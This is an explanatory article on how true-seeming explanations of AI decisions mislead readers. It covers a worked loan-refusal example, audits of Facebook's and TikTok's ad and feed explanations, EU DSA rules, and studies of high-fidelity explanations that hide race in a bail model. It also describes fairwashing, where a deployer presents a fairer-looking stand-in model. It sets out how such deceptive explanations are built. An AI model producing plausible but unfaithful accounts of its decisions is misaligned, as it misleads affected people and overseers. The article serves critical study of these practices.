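# How explanations of AI decisions can hide what matters

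## How an explanation can be true and still hide what matters

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, meant for a person, of why an automated system produced a particular output. Examples include a bank's refusal letter, the coloured patch that hospital software lays over an X-ray, and the paragraph a chatbot adds to support its answer. Engineers have built such explanations since the 1970s, when the medical AI system MYCIN already had an explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). The need has grown as models have become larger, because nobody can tell why a neural network produced an output by reading the raw numbers inside it. People want explanations so that they can correct mistakes, contest unfair decisions and judge how far to trust a system, but an explanation can contain no false statements and still fail to help with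 any of these.

An explanation of an AI decision involves a model, a deployer and a reader. The model computes the output. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use and decides what the explanation shows. The reader is whoever receives the explanation, such as a loan applicant or a doctor. The explanation appears in the explanation interface, the part of the product that presents reasons for the system's output. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, call the deployer in this role the "explanation provider" and point out that it need not own the model it explains.

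Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them after the fact instead of reading them directly from the model's own working. They take several forms. Feature attribution, for which LIME and SHAP are common methods, scores how much each input contributed to the output. A stand-in model is a simple set of rules that imitates the complicated model. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change ("with $200 more income you would have got the loan"). For images, the usual form is a highlighted region, called a saliency map or heat map. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary prose.

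### A refusal at 548 points

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 600 points and approves anyone who ends with 575 or more. One applicant loses 30 points for her postcode, 12 for a short job history and 10 for a missed payment, which leaves her at 548. The lender gives two reasons in its refusal letter, the short job history and the missed payment.

Both reasons in the letter are true, since each lowered the score, and an auditor who checked it line by line would find nothing wrong. But the applicant will read the letter as advice.

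| Penalties that apply | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode, job history, missed payment | 548 | Refusal |
| Postcode only (she has fixed both stated problems) | 570 | Refusal |
| Job history and missed payment only (no postcode penalty) | 578 | Approval |

She is 27 points short, and the two stated reasons together are worth only 22, so she can't get the loan while the postcode penalty remains. Removing that penalty alone would be enough. More awkwardly for the lender, the bottom row also shows that someone with the same job history and the same missed payment, but a postcode that carries no penalty, would be approved, so the reasons in the letter are not enough to explain the refusal.

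This is selective disclosure, which means stating true reasons while leaving out others that would change the reader's judgement. The form of the explanation did not cause the omission, because a complete feature attribution would have ranked the postcode first, and the smallest counterfactual would have changed only the postcode.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by several standards, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

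Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation, used in place of the model, gives the same output as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as 1 minus the explanation's average error when the model's outputs are taken as the right answers. A rule book that reproduces 950 of 1,000 loan decisions has a fidelity of 95%. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if explanations are right 90% of the time, a reader who cannot tell which 10% are wrong has no reason to trust any of them.

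An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output, and even perfect fidelity does not guarantee this. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with a model on every case and still mislead, because correlated inputs can substitute for each other. In the lender example, suppose that everyone in the penalised postcodes rents and everyone elsewhere owns. A stand-in model that deducts 30 points for renting will then reproduce every score, with 100% fidelity, without using postcode. The error appears only when someone acts on the explanation, such as a tenant who buys the flat she lives in and still loses 30 points. Fidelity is an average over applicants as they are now, but a refused applicant wants to know what would happen if she changed something.

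Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be plausible "regardless of whether the model was correct" or the interpretation faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to write similar ones. This training rewards explanations that sound right, but nothing in it ties them to what the model did. The same paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, worse than an obviously bad one.

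Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check. No one can observe a large model's reasons directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of these tests still vary across tasks and models.

The lender's letter is highly plausible, since people expect a lender to care about jobs and missed payments, but it is only partly faithful. If it had replaced the model, it would have approved the applicant at 578, so it also has no fidelity in her case. She cannot tell, because the letter contains no numbers.

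### Five ways to mislead

The letter left something out, and some omission is unavoidable, because a complete account of a model would be as unreadable as the model. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European research centre on regulation, notes that simplifying always means leaving things out, "some of which may be important, at least to some users". An omission matters when the missing item would have changed the reader's mind. Martens and colleagues imagine a woman whose bank tells her that she would have got her loan if she had had an income above $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. The bank withholds a shorter counterfactual, that a man with her file would have got the loan.

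A deployer can also substitute a correlated factor for the real one, as with renting and the postcode. This can make the model look worse than it is. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. A stand-in could imitate it quite accurately with the rule that a person will be arrested because he is black, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in US courts, depended on race.

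A vague explanation can be true but fit almost any case. For example, "Your circumstances did not meet our criteria" applies to everyone a lender turns down. Martens and colleagues note that a deployer may give minimal information in order to discourage further questions. Pictures can be vague too. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other as evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each map shows which part of the image the network used, but not how the network used it.

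The opposite fault is giving too much information. The lender could list every field in the applicant's file with its weight, with the postcode on the third page, without helping her understand the decision. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives the example of a rejected applicant who needed only $200 more income but was sent a SHAP list of the 100 most important features.

Persuasive wording can make an explanation more convincing without changing which facts it includes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Participants rated the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes on its way to an answer, as the least helpful for understanding how the AI got there, though 56.5% of responses still called them helpful. They gave the highest ratings to explanations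 that the researchers had generated separately, after the model had answered. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

### What readers add for themselves

These faults do harm partly because readers fill in what an explanation leaves out. By 2024, Xuan, Small and colleagues had tested this with 200 people in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. The explanations were known to be faithful because the models, which predicted the risk of a chronic disease, were simple enough to read directly. For each explanation, participants judged one statement they could settle from it and one they could not, with "cannot infer" as a possible answer. Depending on the type of explanation, they were right about the first kind of statement between 50% and 85% of the time, but about the second kind at most 39% of the time. People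 who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) later found the same in *Explanation Navigator*, using applications for a higher credit-card limit, a setting close to the loan letter. Seven of nine interviewees assumed the features in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most, which a counterfactual does not show. In an online experiment with 316 people, those who saw only a feature-importance chart recognised 28.7% of the questions it could not answer. For those shown curves of how the score would change with one feature, the figure was 16.4%.

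The interviews suggest that deployers can't solve this problem simply by showing more. When participants got all three types of explanation on one screen, which together answered every question, many stuck to the one they found most intuitive and read the others as confirming it. A chatbot that told people what their explanation could not support, and why, raised recognition to 49.7% for the chart and 34.3% for the curves. When the chatbot also supplied an explanation that did answer the question, recognition rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. That is a large improvement, but nearly half of the errors remained. Participants also had to ask the chatbot at least five questions for each of two sample applicants, and few people who receive a refusal letter get that kind of help.

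### Attention and trust

An explanation can shift a reader's attention without raising trust. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six AI suggestions for changing a shift plan. They did this once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. With the reasons on screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan, where a planner would notice a bad suggestion, fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Staff accepted about as many suggestions with reasons as without (4.50 on average, against 4.44), and their confidence and trust did not change significantly. Some of the shift in attention is due to the time it takes to read the extra text,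 and with 16 people the study could easily have missed a modest change in trust.

Trust can also rise when an explanation offers nothing useful. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots that behaved identically and differed only in how they explained themselves. One robot showed only unlabeled numbers, which were the model's estimates of how good each possible action was. Participants with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand but still rated it more intelligent. Participants without that background took the fact that they couldn't understand it as a sign of intelligence.

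The two effects cause different harms. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, or following a system's output when it is wrong. Misdirected attention can hurt even someone who doesn't trust the system or the people using it. The refused applicant may think the lender is dishonest and still spend a year fixing the two things listed in the letter.

### Design and accident

Ehsan and Riedl did not intend their numbers to mislead anyone, and the result surprised them. They call such unintended effects explainability pitfalls, to distinguish them from dark patterns, which are interfaces that companies design to trick users. Goethals and colleagues focus on deliberate manipulation. Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same decision, so a deployer can pick the one that suits it and remain technically correct. It may do this to promote a belief, to make money, or to escape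 liability, as in fairwashing, which means presenting an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. To make money, an employer could tell a rejected candidate that knowing the programming language Python would have got her an interview, and sell advertising space beside that explanation to a company that teaches Python. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that deployers could even use psychological data about their readers to engineer explanations that win unwarranted trust.

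Leaving something out on purpose isn't always dishonest. A bank that explains exactly which transactions set off its fraud alarm also teaches fraudsters how to avoid it, a problem that Martens and colleagues take seriously. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations that benefit from secrecy will tend to overstate the danger of people gaming the system.

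Nobody can tell from an explanation alone what its author intended. A lawyer who struck out the postcode could have produced the loan letter, but so could a well-meaning designer who told the software to print only factors that applicants can change. The applicant is equally badly off either way. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know who saw the full list of factors, who shortened it, and whether the lender kept using the letter after learning that people who followed it were being refused again. If the lender did, the omission was deliberate from then on, even if it began as an accident.

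Anyone examining a real system needs to establish what the deployer showed, what it left out, who made that choice, and what readers then did. An outsider with access to the model and the letter can compare what the deployer showed with what it left out. They would need internal records or testimony to find out who made the choice, and an experiment or behavioral data to find out what readers did.

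## Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button

Facebook's ad explanations are easier to check than a lender's letter, because anyone can buy an ad on Facebook and the buyer knows whom they asked to reach. Since 2014, a user who opens the menu on an ad and picks "Why am I seeing this ad?" gets a short text with at least one reason. Facebook runs the ad system and writes these texts, which makes it the deployer, but the texts mostly describe the advertiser's choices.

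### How an ad reaches a user

By early 2018, computer scientists in France, Germany and the United States had tested the button with their own ads. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues divide the process behind an ad into data inference, audience selection and an auction.

Facebook uses data inference to turn data about a person, such as pages liked, sites visited and profile details, into attributes such as "new parent" or "interested in electronic music". At the time it also took attributes from data brokers, companies that compile records from shops, public registers and other sources. Brokers supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes it offered in the United States, including people's net worth and use of credit cards.

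In audience selection, the advertiser specifies who should get the ad. Advertisers can combine attributes with AND, OR and NOT, or upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to accounts.

Facebook runs the auction each time a user is due to see an ad. It compares the campaigns that could fill the space, and their bids, and picks a winner. The result therefore depends on rival advertisers and Facebook's matching algorithm as well as on the user.

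The button covered only audience selection. A separate page, Ad Preferences, listed attributes that Facebook had inferred, but neither covered the auction that determined which ad appeared. Even with a perfect explanation from the button, a user would have learned why an advertiser wanted to reach people like her, but not why this ad had beaten the others.

### Complete, correct and misleading

Andreou and colleagues measured the quality of an explanation by comparing the attributes it listed with those the advertiser had chosen. An explanation is complete if it lists every chosen attribute that Facebook knows the user has. If an advertiser targets parents who are interested in tennis, for example, an explanation that lists only "parent" is incomplete. An explanation is correct if it lists only attributes the advertiser chose.

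Most of Facebook's explanations (76%) had a firm part, which began "One reason you're seeing this ad", and a hedged part, which began "There may be other reasons". The researchers call an explanation incorrect if the firm part names an attribute the advertiser didn't use, and misleading if only the hedged part does.

This definition of "misleading" is narrower than the everyday one because it treats selective disclosure as incompleteness. If an advertiser had targeted parents interested in a particular illness and Facebook had mentioned only "parent", the explanation would count as incomplete but not misleading, although the parent reading it might well feel misled. The advantage is that researchers only need to compare the advertiser's list of attributes with Facebook's, and don't have to guess what a reader believed.

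### The 2018 audit

The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly colleagues and family members, who installed a browser extension that saved each ad they saw on Facebook together with its explanation. The extension collected 26,173 ads. The team then bought ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice and targeted them at attributes the volunteers were known to have. To outbid other advertisers, it usually offered €25 per thousand views, compared with the €7 to €8 Facebook suggested. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one monitored user, and the team collected 254 explanations from these, seen by 14 people.

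A sample like this can't show how common a fault such as incompleteness is across Facebook, but one clear example is enough to show that it exists. None of the 26,173 explanations gave more than one attribute in the part stated as certain. Yet the researchers had targeted users with two attributes at once in 51 of their own campaigns, and with three in 28. The users who got these ads had all the targeted attributes, but Facebook never showed them more than one.

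In three campaigns, the researchers excluded people with a certain attribute, but the exclusion did not appear in Facebook's explanations. This omission matters because ProPublica had already shown that advertisers could exclude users from housing ads by race. When the researchers chose an attribute from the data broker Acxiom, users learned only that the audience was "based on data provided by Acxiom". Users on an uploaded list could learn that they were on it, but not whether the advertiser had supplied their email address, phone number or something else.

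### Which reason Facebook showed

Facebook showed only one attribute, so the researchers tried to work out how it chose which one. The order in which they had entered the attributes made no difference in four campaigns, but 61 further campaigns indicated that the type of attribute mattered.

| Types of attribute in the campaign | Type that Facebook showed | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic, with interest, uploaded contact data or behaviour | Demographic | 16 |
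| Interest, with uploaded contact data or behaviour | Interest | 41 |
| Uploaded contact data, with behaviour | Uploaded contact data | 4 |

There were no exceptions, but some comparisons have less evidence than others. Of the 41 campaigns in the middle row, 36 compared interests with contact data alone, and the ranking of contact data above behaviour is based on four campaigns.

When an advertiser targeted two attributes of the same type, Facebook appeared to explain the ad with the one that more people had. The researchers ran 23 campaigns of this kind and collected 52 explanations, all of which gave the more common attribute. For example, the explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) gave "video games" as the reason. Andreou and colleagues say these results suggest that Facebook follows this rule but do not prove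 it.

Such a rule serves the reader poorly. Suppose 90% of users have one attribute, 1% have another, and the two are unrelated. An ad for people with both can reach 0.9% of users. Dropping the common attribute would expand the audience only to 1%, while dropping the rare one would expand it to 90%. Facebook would have named the common attribute, even though the rare one accounts for almost all of the narrowing.

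Rare attributes, such as an illness or a money problem, are often sensitive, but the researchers point out that a political leaning can be more common than playing tennis and still be more private. The order of types made things worse because behaviour came last, and earlier research had found that people often consider behavioural attributes more sensitive than demographic ones.

The rule also gave advertisers a way to hide their criteria. An advertiser who wanted to conceal a rare attribute could add a very popular one of the same type, which would barely change the audience but would appear in the explanation instead. Alan Mislove, one of the researchers, told the news site Quartz that whoever places an ad could predict which explanation a user would see. The audit did not look for advertisers doing this, so it does not show whether any did. But the weakness meant that an advertiser could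 make an explanation misleading even though Facebook wrote the text.

### A location that no advertiser had chosen

In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location. Facebook still said, in the hedged part of every explanation, that the advertiser might want to reach people who lived in or near a particular place, which was always the user's location at the time. The researchers suspect that Facebook filled in the location automatically. This finding is why they call Facebook's explanations "misleading" in the technical sense.

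A user in Paris loses little by believing that a holiday advertiser is looking for Parisians, but she cannot tell whether the advertiser really used that criterion or Facebook filled it in automatically. Andreou and colleagues wrote that they did not believe Facebook was constructing misleading explanations on purpose. That seems fair, since the explanation looks like a badly filled-in template, although an outside audit could not have established Facebook's intent.

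Facebook told Quartz that it was working on the location problem. It defended the word "may" by saying that its algorithm could have shown an ad for reasons other than the advertiser's selections. This is true, but the sentence containing "may" was about what the advertiser wanted.

On showing a single attribute, Matt Hural, a product manager at Facebook, said that in the company's tests people "prefer a few reasons why an ad was delivered", so that they can adjust their settings. Quartz found partial support for this in a small academic study, whose participants disliked explanations that felt creepy but wanted specific ones. A preference for short explanations is a good reason to show one attribute instead of six, but not to choose the most common one. Andreou and colleagues did not object to short explanations, and suggested ranking attributes by how rare or how sensitive they are.

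Facebook responded to the risk of abuse by saying that it reviews every ad before publication to try to catch malicious advertisers. This may work, but it leaves users dependent on the reviewers, even though one purpose of an explanation is to help people notice problems themselves.

Facebook soon closed some of these gaps. In 2018, it stopped offering advertisers the data brokers' attributes. From 2019, users could see which business had uploaded a list with their details and which advertisers had used it to show them an ad in the previous 90 days, according to Meta's *Understand Why You’re Seeing Certain Ads* (2019).

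### After AI took over much of the targeting

The larger change was in how audiences were selected. Between 2022 and 2024, Facebook removed thousands of attributes from its advertising tools under pressure from civil-rights settlements, privacy rules and public criticism. During those years it also promoted Advantage+, a set of AI tools that can find an audience without detailed criteria from the advertiser, based on people's past purchases, their browsing and the ads that similar users responded to.

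In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova examined how this had affected the explanations (*Why am I Still Seeing This*, 2024). They collected 3,868 ads from 201 Facebook users in three rounds, about a week apart. Unlike the 2018 team, they had not bought the ads, so they did not know the advertisers' settings. They therefore looked at ads for things that only people in a certain area could use, such as local events and houses for sale. Someone must have aimed such an ad at the area or at people with some connection to the business, and a useful explanation would mention that targeting.

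The explanations for 67% of the local ads gave only generic criteria: age, gender, language or a location no more precise than the United States. Another 17% mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned some activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website. Castleman and Korolova think Advantage+ is probably the cause, but they call their evidence circumstantial because neither Meta's public figures nor the explanations show which advertisers use it.

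If they are right, the measures from 2018 would miss the problem. An advertiser who asks Meta to find customers among American adults has chosen two criteria, location and age, and an explanation that lists both is complete and correct. But Meta's own model later makes the selection that matters. In 2018 Facebook had the advertiser's full list of reasons and showed one of them, but it seems that by 2024 a full list often didn't exist.

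The same study tested "See less", a setting that lets users ask for fewer ads on a topic. Facebook promised that people who used it "won't get as many ads about that topic". The researchers assigned each participant to one of two topics, parenting or body weight control, and asked a randomly chosen half of them to mark their topic "See less". They then scored every ad by how closely it related to the topic, counting loosely related ads as half.

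| Topic and group | Related ads in the first round | Related ads in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control, no change | 2.9% | 16.1% |

On both topics, people who used the setting did somewhat better than those who did not, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.229 for parenting and 0.129 for weight). The researchers probably caused at least part of the rise in weight ads, because they asked participants who had seen no related ads to visit related advertisers' websites. Only 74 people used the setting, and nobody supplied more than 22 ads, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, a week after people used "See less", more than a tenth of their ads were still about the topic they had asked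 to avoid.

The explanations didn't help in finding out why. Most of those attached to the remaining parenting and weight ads were generic too, and a person can do little with the knowledge that an advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. Hural had defended short explanations in 2018 because they helped people adjust their settings, but for most of these ads they no longer did.

### TikTok's reasons for its videos

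TikTok explains why it shows users individual videos in their feeds, as well as ads. According to Social Media Today, the possible reasons it lists include what a user watches, likes, shares, comments on or searches for, the accounts they follow, and what is new or popular in their region. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested these reasons with automated accounts, so the researchers knew everything each account had done.

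TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. Facebook qualified its invented location with "may", but TikTok stated its false reason as fact. Under the criteria Andreou and colleagues used for Facebook's explanations, TikTok's explanation is incorrect, which is worse than misleading. TikTok also always included reasons so general that they fitted anyone, such as "This video is popular in your country".

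The two faults may do different damage. A user who has never commented can spot the false reason, if she remembers, and may then distrust the rest. She has no way to spot the fault in the popular-video reason, which may even be true.

These results may be out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated earlier audits of the platform's recommendations in January and February 2025 and got substantially different results from those of about three years before. They also found signs that TikTok sometimes ignores the likes and follows of automated accounts, which makes such accounts an imperfect guide to what people experience. They did not set out to test the explanations again, so Mousavi and colleagues' 34% describes TikTok before the middle of 2024.

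TikTok's "Not Interested" option, its closest equivalent to "See less", seems to work better. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, found that it was the most effective explicit way to reduce a topic, but that TikTok had made it hard to find. Once accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic often came to dominate their feeds again.

### The button in 2026

Meta has since added a summary, by topic, of how a user's activity on and off its services "may inform the machine learning models" that choose ads (Pavón, 2023, *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*). The summary started on Facebook and reached Instagram's feed in October 2023, Stories in May 2024 and Reels in April 2025. Gizmodo welcomed the better overview in *Want to Know Why You're Seeing Those Facebook Ads?* but found that the exact data Meta holds "remains vague".

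A user who clicks the button now sees the advertiser's choices and, separately, a summary of her own activity. The summary partly covers the role of Meta's models. But it is hedged in the same way as the old location line, and it lists activities that may have mattered without telling her which ones did. A Meta help page still online in August 2026 describes the tool in almost the same words as the 2023 announcement.

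Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would also use people's conversations with its AI products to personalise ads and posts, giving its models more data.

On 1 June 2026 Meta began adding a panel called "About this ad" to the same menu. According to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025), a post updated that day, the panel will contain labels for AI-generated images and, where available, the name of whoever paid for the ad or benefits from it. This information helps people judge an ad, but it does not explain why a particular person received it.

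### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, requires such explanations. Most of it has applied since 17 February 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the company is based (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025), so it binds both Meta and TikTok.

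According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires that users be able to recognise an ad, see on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, and learn the main targeting parameters and how to change them.

This information must be "directly and easily accessible from the advertisement" and must concern the particular ad and the particular person. The rules for feeds are less demanding. Article 27, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, only requires platforms to set out the most significant criteria in their terms and conditions, so TikTok can give a general description instead of explaining each video.

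Facebook's old habit of naming the most common attribute would be hard to reconcile with a duty to give the "main parameters", since the most common attribute narrows the audience least. The duty also covers whatever determines who receives an ad, which on a natural reading includes the platform's own models. In late 2025, Zard, Goga (one of the 2018 researchers) and colleagues reported in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025* that explanations on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X were inconsistent and incomplete, and almost never revealed whether the advertiser or the platform had made a choice. On YouTube, test profiles that had opted out of personalisation got explanations that listed only age and general location, although their search terms had triggered the ads. The group wants platforms to list separately the advertiser's criteria, the platform's own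 inferences and the effects of its delivery algorithms, with actual values such as "interest: budget travel".

Article 26 also forbids ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion. But Zard and colleagues note that an advertiser can reach much the same people without a profile, by placing an ad beside a video called "Coping with depression".

Enforcement of the DSA has so far concentrated on other duties, and none of the cases described here concerns the reasons Meta gives people for the ads they see. The European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million, against X on 5 December 2025. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that one of the three breaches concerned X's public archive of ads, which researchers could not use reliably. The Commission has made only preliminary findings against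 Meta. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta is in noncompliance* records one from October 2025 about researchers' access to data and about tools for users. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), from April, concerned children under 13. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), from 3 December 2026, concerned scam ads, for which Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

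## A bail model whose explanation left out race

Researchers could check Facebook's explanations against the advertiser's own list of criteria. A model that learns its rules from data has no such list, so the usual check is fidelity, or how often the explanation's output matches the model's. In a study published in 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether explanations with high fidelity can still mislead readers. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail, and produced three explanations that each matched it more than 97% of the time. They then asked law students whether they would trust the model.

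### The model and its explanations

Police in the United States arrest more than 10 million people a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial or must wait in jail, sometimes for months. The judge has to predict whether the defendant would flee or commit another crime, and a model can learn to make the same prediction from past cases. The researchers used records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The records listed 37 features of each defendant, such as age, race, housing and criminal history, and showed who later fled or offended again.

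The researchers first asked 47 law students which of these features a bail model should use and which it should ignore. The students all said it should ignore race and gender. They most wanted it to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with a similar result, in which most laypeople wanted race, sex and age kept out of tools that predict reoffending.

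Lakkaraju and Bastani then built the model the students had argued against, one that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. It was a set of if-then rules, one of which classed a Black man who paid no rent as risky. The model correctly classified 83% of the defendants in a test set. Because people could read the rules, the researchers could show some students the model itself and find out what they thought of it. Other students saw only an explanation.

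The researchers adapted MUSE, a program that searches for a small set of if-then rules that imitates a model. MUSE normally balances fidelity against simplicity. The researchers added a list of features it had to leave out and a reward for including features that readers like. They varied these two settings to produce three explanations of the same model. They then randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and asked, "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

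| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but no race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Of the three explanations, the one that included race and gender had the highest fidelity, but the students trusted it least, even though it also included the two features they liked. Most of the reasons they gave concerned whether race and gender appeared. Leaving those features out lowered fidelity by at most 1.6 percentage points, so a reader who relied on the fidelity score would have had little reason to prefer the explanation that mentioned race.

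### Why different reasons can give the same answers

Lakkaraju and Bastani use an example to prove that this can happen even at 100% fidelity. In the example, each person has two numbers, a permitted feature x₁ and a prohibited feature x₂, which are always equal. The model B outputs 1 if x₂ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The explanation E applies the same rule to x₁.

The model and the explanation both give 1 for a person with the values (0.4, 0.4) and 0 for a person with (−1.3, −1.3). The error L(E, B) is the share of people for whom the two outputs differ. It is zero here, so the fidelity, 1 − L(E, B), is 100%, even though the model uses only the prohibited feature and the explanation contains only the permitted one. They would disagree about someone with the values (0.4, −0.4), but a fidelity test will never detect the difference because no such person exists in the data.

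Real features seldom match so neatly. A second theorem covers the general case, in which the remaining features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones approximately. It uses three further quantities:

- r is the error of the best substitute model that avoids the prohibited features, measured against the original model B.
- a is the extra error that comes from requiring an explanation of this substitute to satisfy the reader too, by leaving out the prohibited features and including the desired ones.
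- t is the largest error the reader will tolerate.

If E is now the best explanation of B without any restrictions, an explanation that hides the prohibited features will satisfy the reader whenever

L(E, B) + 2r + a ≤ t

The term r counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the substitute and back. Explaining the substitute instead of the original can add an error of up to r, and applying that explanation to the original can add up to r more. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model in 1% of cases, r is 1% and a is 0.5%. The explanation that hides race will then disagree with the model in at most 3.5% of cases, so a reader who tolerates 5% will accept it.

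A substitute that ignores race can also match the model closely if race hardly affects the model's outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute their result to other features standing in for race, but a fidelity of 98% would also be possible if race appeared in the model's rules and rarely changed the outcome.

Researchers can measure how well other information reveals race. California requires prosecutors to make a first decision on charges from police reports with all mention of race, names and skin colour removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood developed redaction software that half of the state's counties use. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), they examined what remains after this redaction. They had a language model score the racial clues in 1,445 reports from 36 states, then fitted a statistical model to predict from those scores whether the arrested person was white.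 They compared pairs of reports from the same county, one about a white person and one about someone who was not, and counted how often the statistical model gave the white person the higher probability of being white. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The prediction ranked 82% of pairs correctly with the full reports and 70% with the legally required redactions. Also removing addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles and eye colour lowered this to 63%. Race can therefore still be partly predicted after its most obvious signs are removed. When race can be only partly reconstructed, a model that relies heavily on it will be hard to imitate without it, and an explanation that omits race will have lower fidelity.

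Fidelity also depends on which cases go into the average. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested stand-in models of the kind used to explain a single decision. They matched the original model markedly less well on cases similar to the one being explained than across the wider set. Most of the test cases were less similar, so the overall score overstated how well the stand-ins matched the model on cases like the one being explained.

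### What 41 students can show

The bail study gives percentages without group sizes, but most of the sizes can be worked out. With 41 students in four groups, 9.1% must be one student out of 11, 10% one out of 10, and 70% seven out of 10. That leaves 10 students for the last group, but no whole number out of 10 gives 88%. Eight out of nine is 88.9%, which would also fit the paper's statement that trust rose 9.8 times, so one answer may be missing.

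Even with groups this small, the main result is very unlikely to be luck. On these counts, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender would have deployed the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who did not. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 100,000 tries. The difference between 70% and 88% could be luck, since it amounts to one or two students. If mentioning jail terms and missed court dates had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about a third of the time.

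It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this setting. The students had already told the researchers that race and gender did not belong in a bail model, which may have primed them to look for those two features. They answered one yes-or-no question about deploying a model and made no decisions about defendants. The study used one dataset and one model, which the researchers had designed to be untrustworthy.

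All the students also received a warning that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes. This meant that a feature missing from the explanation might still be affecting the model's decisions. The warning was far from enough, since most of the students whose explanation omitted race trusted the model anyway. Because every group received the warning, the study cannot show whether it made anyone more cautious.

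### Fairwashing

The bail explanation made the model look fair by omitting the names of two features. A deployer can go further and present a stand-in model whose decisions are more equal than those of the model in use. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term for any attempt to make people wrongly believe that a model meets ethical standards. They imagine a company that has to explain its decisions about a group of people who have complained.

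To test this, the researchers trained models on two well-known datasets. They used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and Florida court records to predict reoffending. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who received a given prediction, comparing women with men in the census data and Black with white defendants in the court data. A program then generated many short lists of rules that imitated each model, favouring lists with high fidelity and low unfairness. The researchers chose the list with the highest fidelity among those that at least halved the unfairness.

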